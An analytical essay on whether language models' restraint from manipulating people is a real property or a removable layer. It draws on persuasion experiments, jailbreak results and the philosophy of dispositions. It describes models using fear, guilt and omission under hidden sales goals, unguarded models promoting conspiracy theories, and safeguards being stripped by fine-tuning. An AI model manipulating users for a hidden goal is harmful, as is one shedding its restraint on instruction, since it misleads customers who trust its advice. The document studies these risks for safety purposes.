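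An instruction that looks harmless may therefore put the model in nearly the same internal state as the instruction it was trained under. A developer could use this similarity to search for risky prompts without guessing their wording. The evidence is only a correlation, though, because Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the behavior changed.

None of these tests involved withholding persuasion or measured whether a recovered behavior could influence anyone. The behaviors tested were a persona, writing in capital letters, bad advice and flattery, and the models had learned most of them from a fairly small amount of fine-tuning. Persuasive skill comes from pretraining, so restraint from manipulation may be harder to tie to a single instruction and might return or disappear in different ways. The results are still relevant to testing for manipulation, because a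 model that never shows a behavior under standard test prompts may show it often when the context changes.

### Manipulation on request and in pursuit of a goal

In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested how a change of instructions affects Gemini 3 Pro, a widely used model. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model for at least five exchanges. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

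In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to invent information or deceive the participant.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the model was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The weights were the same, so the instructions alone made manipulative replies more than three times as common. The most frequent cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups.

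The 8.8% doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people by default, because no group talked with a model that had no goal. A language model identified the cues and could have missed misleading omissions.

More cues didn't reliably mean more influence. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, but the two didn't clearly differ. In the investment experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but not clearly better at getting people to switch sides or stake a small bonus on their choice.

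One reason is that the techniques don't all work. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant agreeing with it. Agreement was more likely when it attacked other groups or tried to make people distrust their surroundings. These correlations don't establish cause and effect, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini might also have used fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

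Both versions could also influence people without any manipulative cues. They argued for one side, answered objections and chose which facts to mention. The study counted any resulting change of mind as influence. If ordinary argument accounts for most of this influence, as the results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, adding threats or guilt may contribute little and put some people off.

The pattern differed on health, where the model given only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, while the version told to manipulate got more people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's health safeguards made its conversation less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other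 people, so they were harder for the model to beat.

The study therefore shows that a prompt can greatly increase how often a model tries manipulative techniques without making the model much more persuasive. Conversely, a company could eliminate these techniques and still have a model that quietly moves people toward a hidden goal.

### When the prompt is a business instruction

Resistance to jailbreaks varies greatly between companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of July 2026 against known jailbreaks for getting help with weapons and cyberattacks. It found none that worked broadly on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many that did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the best of these results may be a poor guide to manipulation in customer service, because a business can cause it without a jailbreak.

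Akbulut and colleagues point out that instructions like the ones in their hidden-goal version can look innocuous because they only state an aim. For example, a shop might tell its assistant to sell more extended warranties. A filter that looks for attacks would not flag that instruction, and blocking every commercial goal would also block tools that honest salespeople use.

The theorem about prompts is also less relevant here, because it concerns behavior that training has made rare, whereas companies train their models to follow business instructions routinely. The model only has to pursue a permitted goal by means its developer would prefer it not to use, such as suggesting that a warranty offer is about to end. The shop doesn't need a long prompt to outweigh the model's training for that.

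The customer usually can't see the instruction and may take the reply for neutral advice. One sentence from the shop also affects every conversation, while a typical jailbreak affects only the person who typed it. If the shop were busy, the model could manipulate many customers even at a rate well below 8.8%, and no single reply would need to look alarming.

Standing instructions can also strengthen restraint, as the truthfulness instruction did in the conspiracy experiments. But the shop may lose sales by adding one, so the developer would have to make the model's restraint hold even when the model is given only a legitimate goal. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same customer questions with and without a sales target, then comparing the facts it leaves out and the manipulative cues it uses.

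## Does retained persuasive skill make non-manipulation removable?

A jailbreak, a sales target or a short round of fine-tuning can bring out manipulation in a model whose developer trained it to hold back. One might conclude that the model was never really non-manipulative. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The skill a model uses for legitimate persuasion is enough for manipulation.
2. Restraint is a small change to the model, separable from that skill.
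3. People can cheaply undo small, separable changes.
4. Whatever people can cheaply undo is not a property of the model.

Experiments provide evidence about the first three claims. The fourth is philosophical and the weakest of the four, but the practical worry can still be justified without it.

### Is the skill for honest persuasion enough?

The best evidence is that GPT-4o without its safeguards shifted people's beliefs about as much when it promoted a conspiracy theory as when it debunked one. Costello and colleagues call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use" and suggest this is because people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a statement that looks like a fact can persuade them whether or not it is true.

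But manipulation can involve much more than supposed facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics a man named Irving might use to change Tonya's plans. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, but he might also make her doubt her own judgment or sulk until she gives in. Sulking works only on someone who values the relationship, and wearing down a person's confidence takes time and close attention to them. A model could therefore be very good at arguing but bad at both of these tactics.

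Most persuasion experiments would miss this difference. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short to show what a companion app could do over several months.

Still, some kinds of manipulation need nothing beyond what good advice needs. The encyclopedia entry cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon who knows this can use it to calm a frightened patient or to sell an unnecessary operation. Similarly, to leave out the one fact that would change a user's mind, or to put it first, a model has to know which fact that is.

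Under Noggle's 1996 theory, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer believes, so an honest speaker and a manipulative one need not differ in skill. That would make the first step true almost by definition. But *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which calls this the most influential account, argues that it "fails where it matters most". The experiments are a safer basis, and they support the first step for invention, exaggeration and selective omission. They don't settle whether it holds for manipulation that depends on a long relationship.

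### Could developers leave the skill out?

If persuasion and manipulation rely on the same skill, a developer could try to prevent manipulation by building a model that persuades badly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Teaching a model to refuse leaves its persuasive skill latent, so a developer who wanted to withhold the skill would have to make sure the model lacked it.

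Filtering the pretraining data did roughly this for knowledge of biological threats, because the relevant facts were in a small share of the documents. Persuasion seems to be spread much more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, none of it aimed at persuasion. The models were still about 1.8 points more persuasive for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to pretrain them.

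The simplest explanation is that persuasion improves with general knowledge and fluency. Most of the larger models were also trained on more text, including more persuasive text, so the comparison can't rule out a narrower source of persuasive skill. But nobody has identified a source that filtering the training data could remove.

It is also hard to say what a model without persuasive skill would be like. Suppose a patient wants to stop taking antibiotics early because the fever has gone. To explain the doctor's advice well, a model has to work out what the patient probably believes, find a reason that addresses that belief and respond to the next objection, which is persuasion as well as explanation. A model can teach most of biology without knowing the recipe for a toxin, but it can't tutor well if it can't tell which reasons will make sense to a student.

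However, persuasive skill comes in degrees, and developers don't have to provide all of it. They can decline to train models specifically to persuade. They can also restrict how a model communicates with people. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation. A fundraising product that drafts letters but doesn't chat with donors would give up that advantage. These choices reduce the harm a model can do, but they don't remove its persuasive skill.

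### Refusing and answering differently

The claim that restraint is small and separable has good support for refusals in small open models, where changing one internal direction or training for a few steps can switch them off. One proposed explanation is that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation.

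Much of what people want from a non-manipulative assistant is behavior other than refusal. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly resisted promoting conspiracy theories by arguing against them. Nobody has shown that a few internal directions control that kind of restraint.

A habit that runs through a whole reply isn't necessarily hard to remove, though. About a thousand truthful arguments were enough to make Chang and colleagues' model take sides more often. The argument therefore depends on whether restraint is easy to undo, not strictly on whether it is a small change inside the model. Researchers have to test how easily each kind of restraint can be undone.

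"Separable" also implies a more complete separation than the evidence shows. GPT-4o kept most of its persuasive skill when it lost its safeguards, but it became less honest. Refusal and honesty may partly depend on the same features of the model, or the fine-tuning may simply have been broad enough to affect both. Either way, the model became a less reliable persuader, which matters to a business that wants to avoid being sued over its sales claims but hardly matters to someone spreading conspiracy theories.

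### Who does the undoing

Whether restraint is cheap to undo depends on who is trying. Four groups are in very different positions:

| Who | What they can change | Who is exposed | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Their own messages | The user and anyone they send the replies to | Yes, by retraining the model or closing the account |
| A business using the developer's service | Standing instructions and sometimes, through fine-tuning, the model's weights | The business's customers | Yes, if the developer notices |
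| Someone with a copy of the weights | Everything | Anyone they can reach | No |
| The developer | Everything, in the next version | Every user of that version | Yes |

How hard it is for a user to get the company's model to manipulate people depends on how well the model resists jailbreaks. A business often doesn't need a jailbreak, because giving the model a permitted sales target may be enough.

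Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, give more protection than open ones, but less of it if the developer sells fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't fine-tune many of the closed models they tested, so they relied on software that chose among the models' drafts. GPT-4o is also closed, but FAR.AI made an unguarded version of it. A fine-tuning service gives customers some of the power that comes with having the weights, though the developer can still inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw it. The developer can't do this once someone has downloaded the weights.

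Each new round of training by the developer can weaken a model's restraint without any attack. This risk is easy to overlook because the developer built the restraint. Gemini 3 Pro argued for far more harmful proposals than its predecessor had. A company that rewards a model for holding people's attention may unintentionally weaken its restraint. The change reaches every user at once, and customers who never changed a setting have no reason to suspect it.

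Anyone with the weights can therefore easily undo small, separable changes, and a fine-tuning customer often can too. Undoing them may be hard for a user with only a chat window, who can't directly alter the model's internals even when the change involves a single internal direction. Most of the evidence on how hard these changes are to undo comes from models far smaller than the leading closed ones.

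### Packing, skins and masks

The fourth step moves from what people can do to a model to what the model is like. Philosophers have a well-developed account of such dispositions, which began with the fragility of glass.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when struck. On the simplest definition, a glass has this disposition if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample from the philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the fragility by preventing the break without changing the glass itself.

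Some safeguards block a language model's behavior without changing the model itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, and count content filters and the developer's standing instructions as background conditions. On that convention, a filter that blocks manipulative replies doesn't make the model any less disposed to produce them.

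Trained restraint is harder to classify because it is in the model's weights. It counts as a mask only if an object can mask its own disposition, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, denies that a thing's disposition can be masked by something intrinsic to that thing. Handfield and Bird, discussing rule-following in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, likewise argue that a factor can't mask a person's disposition if it is both relatively permanent and intrinsic to that person. Trained restraint seems to meet both conditions, since it is part of the model and stays there through millions of conversations unless someone retrains the model.

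Sungho Choi, another philosopher on this side, warns of absurd results if objects can mask their own dispositions. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, describes two of Choi's examples. Aluminum would be disposed to rust but masked by its protective layer of oxide, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky but masked by their ability to fly. It seems more sensible to say that aluminum isn't disposed to rust. By the same reasoning, a model whose training reliably stops it from manipulating people isn't disposed to manipulate them.

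On the other side, Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones. Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it whole without harm, but peeling it wouldn't make it poisonous, because the flesh was already poisonous.

The removable-layer argument needs a model to be like the berry, but the berry doesn't support the argument's last step, because the skin is part of the berry. Johansen (2025), in *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, defends internal masks and gives a closer parallel. John has always tended to ramble when nervous. He has resolved to stop, and while his resolve holds, he rambles less than most people. On Johansen's theory, John has two real and opposing dispositions, one to ramble and one not to.

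So both sides in this dispute have reason to reject the fourth step, because restraint in the weights is a property of the model whether or not internal masks are possible. If they are impossible, training changed the model's disposition. If they are possible, the model has a disposition to manipulate and an opposing disposition to hold back.

The berry comparison also holds only if something harmful lies underneath the safeguards. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations when instructed to, and argued against them in 98% when instructed to do that. It seems to have been a skilled persuader that followed instructions, with no sign of a standing preference for misleading people. Fine-tuning on material that teaches manipulation could produce such a preference, but the preference would then come from the new training.

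### Which circumstances count

Kittle proposes that a disposition is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances. He imagines Ally, a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they break when dropped. She puts a rod on the pile of those that break when she is in her laboratory, at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, but would put the same rod on the other pile in her kitchen. Ally isn't contradicting herself, because she is describing two different dispositions. The rod is disposed to break when dropped in the laboratory but not when dropped in the kitchen.

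The claim "This model doesn't manipulate people" is incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of requests were tested. GPT-4o refused direct requests for help with terrible acts but often promoted the same acts when instructed to. A developer who reports only the results for direct requests leaves out the cases where the model promoted those acts.

Dispositions can also vary in strength. An irritable man doesn't lose his temper every time someone provokes him. Kittle suggests that an object can have two opposing dispositions in the same circumstances if neither has to show itself most of the time. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5.2 promoted conspiracy theories in about a fifth of conversations and argued against them in more than three-fifths. By that lenient standard, it was disposed to do both, and calling it simply restrained or unrestrained would lose information.

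This approach distinguishes jailbreaks from fine-tuning, which the four-step argument treats alike. A jailbreak changes only the model's circumstances, so if many of the inputs a model is likely to receive make it manipulate people, the unmodified model is poorly restrained. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights, which fine-tuning changes. A fine-tuned copy is therefore strictly a different model, and its behavior doesn't show that the original lacked restraint.

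They regard this way of drawing the line as largely a convention, which people should choose for its usefulness. Someone deciding whether a company should publish its weights might sensibly choose a different convention and consider all the models that others could make from those weights in an afternoon.

### Other traits, and other people

Very few traits would belong to a model if being easy to change ruled them out. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can also change a model's politeness, its willingness to help or the language it answers in. How easy a trait is to change also depends on the tools available. If someone invented a faster fine-tuning method tomorrow, the fourth step would imply that a model sitting untouched on a disk had lost some of its properties.

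Toughened glass is a better comparison than packed glass. Manufacturers heat the glass and cool it quickly, which compresses the surface and makes it stronger. Reheating the glass and cooling it slowly reverses the treatment, but the toughness was still a property of the glass itself rather than a covering on fragile glass.

People also have skills they decline to use. An experienced nurse knows how to frighten a patient into agreeing to a procedure, but her restraint is still her own. Philosophers who write about free will imagine more drastic cases, in which someone reprograms most of a person's mental states. The encyclopedia entry on manipulation calls this "global manipulation". If it happened to the nurse and she began bullying patients, her colleagues would say that somebody had changed her, and they would still believe she had once been kind.

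The comparison with people has limits. The nurse has reasons for her restraint and can resist pressure to abandon it. A stranger can't alter her in a few minutes or put a thousand altered copies of her to work. People also expect good character to hold up under pressure, and would think less of her honesty if she gave it up for the first small bribe. By that standard, a model's restraint is real but shallow if a one-line instruction can remove it.

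The fourth step can be weakened to the claim that restraint people can cheaply undo gives little protection against anyone who wants to undo it. This follows from the evidence on cost and doesn't depend on what counts as a property. It is also more precise, because it leaves open how much protection the restraint gives everyone else. Most customers of a bank's assistant, for example, will never try to retrain it, and the trained restraint is present in all their conversations, though it still has to withstand the bank's own instructions.

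### How much difference removal could make

A simple calculation shows why attempt rates matter so much when skill stays constant:

harmful influence per conversation = attempt rate × effect per attempt.

GPT-5.2 tried to promote conspiracy theories in 21.4% of conversations, while standard GPT-4o, unguarded GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried in 97%. If someone removed GPT-5.2's restraint, and its rate rose to 97% while each attempt still raised belief by 12 points, the total increase in belief over 1,000 conversations would go from 2,568 points (214 × 12) to 11,640 (970 × 12), or about 4.5 times as much.

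This is hypothetical. Nobody has published such a test on GPT-5.2, the 97% comes from other models, and the 12 points are roughly the effect of standard GPT-4o. The theories GPT-5.2 did argue for may also have been unusually plausible, in which case its arguments might be less persuasive for the others.

Stripping the safeguards would increase harmful influence even if it made the model somewhat less persuasive. If the model lost a quarter of its persuasive skill, its harmful influence would still be 3.4 times as great. It would have to lose about 78% of its skill to offset the extra attempts. Clumsy retraining could do that much damage, but unguarded GPT-4o shows that safeguards can be removed without it.

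The formula also counts a conversation without an attempt as having no effect, which is wrong for GPT-5.2. The model mostly argued against the theories, and average belief in them fell by 14 points. If its attempts raised belief by 12 points, the other conversations must have lowered it by about 21. At a 97% attempt rate, average belief would instead rise by about 11 points. Removing the restraint would therefore shift the average effect by 25 points per person, which can't be expressed as a multiple because the effect changes direction. The 4.5 multiple is still useful for counting people misled, since correcting one person's beliefs doesn't help another who has been misled.

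Both measures describe beliefs just after a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their political opinions remained. If the effect on conspiracy beliefs faded at the same rate, the 11,640 points would shrink to about 4,200–4,900, but the ratio would stay the same.

Someone who wants to spread conspiracy theories also doesn't need to remove GPT-5.2's restraint, because an unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 will promote them. Restraint in one company's model does little to stop a person who can choose among models. It better protects people who use that model for other reasons, and the customers of businesses built on it.

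### Three positions

Developers could withhold the skill, keep it and strengthen the model's restraint, or keep it and rely on safeguards outside the model.

If a model truly lacks a skill, no jailbreak can bring it out, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get it. For a narrow body of dangerous facts, withholding is therefore probably the best available protection for open models. Withholding persuasive skill, however, would also remove abilities people value, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory, and nobody knows how to do it without damaging the model's ability to explain things. Supporters of withholding have a better case when they ask only that companies not train for persuasion, since few customers would miss that training.

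Supporters of stronger restraint can point to GPT-5.2, which had considerable persuasive skill but often resisted misusing it. Restraint trained into the weights stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including in a business's product where the developer can't read every instruction. It can also affect which facts the model mentions, whereas a filter can't detect facts the model leaves out. But the developer has to build restraint deliberately, topic by topic as far as anyone can tell. A model with too much of it won't help a charity write a moving letter. Whoever holds the weights can also remove it.

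Safeguards outside the model include filters, account limits and human review. A developer can update them in a day without retraining the model. They can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as an assistant that leaves the arrangement fee out of a thousand loan recommendations. These safeguards work well as long as people can use the model only through a system that applies them.

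But manipulation is hard to filter. Costello and colleagues suggest that automated monitors for deception may have as much trouble as fact-checkers with misleading arguments made of true statements. Telling people about the influence could help more. On one account in the encyclopedia entry, manipulation is hidden influence, which works in ways the target isn't, and couldn't easily become, aware of. A notice that the assistant earns money from warranties would make some of that influence visible. Such a notice would do less against nagging and guilt trips, which people generally notice as they happen.

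For a closed model, strengthened restraint and outside safeguards each prevent some failures that the other misses, so a developer has little reason to use only one. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model without the outside safeguards and train away its restraint. Since withholding persuasive skill isn't yet practical, the most effective decision left to the developer is whether to publish the weights of a highly persuasive model.
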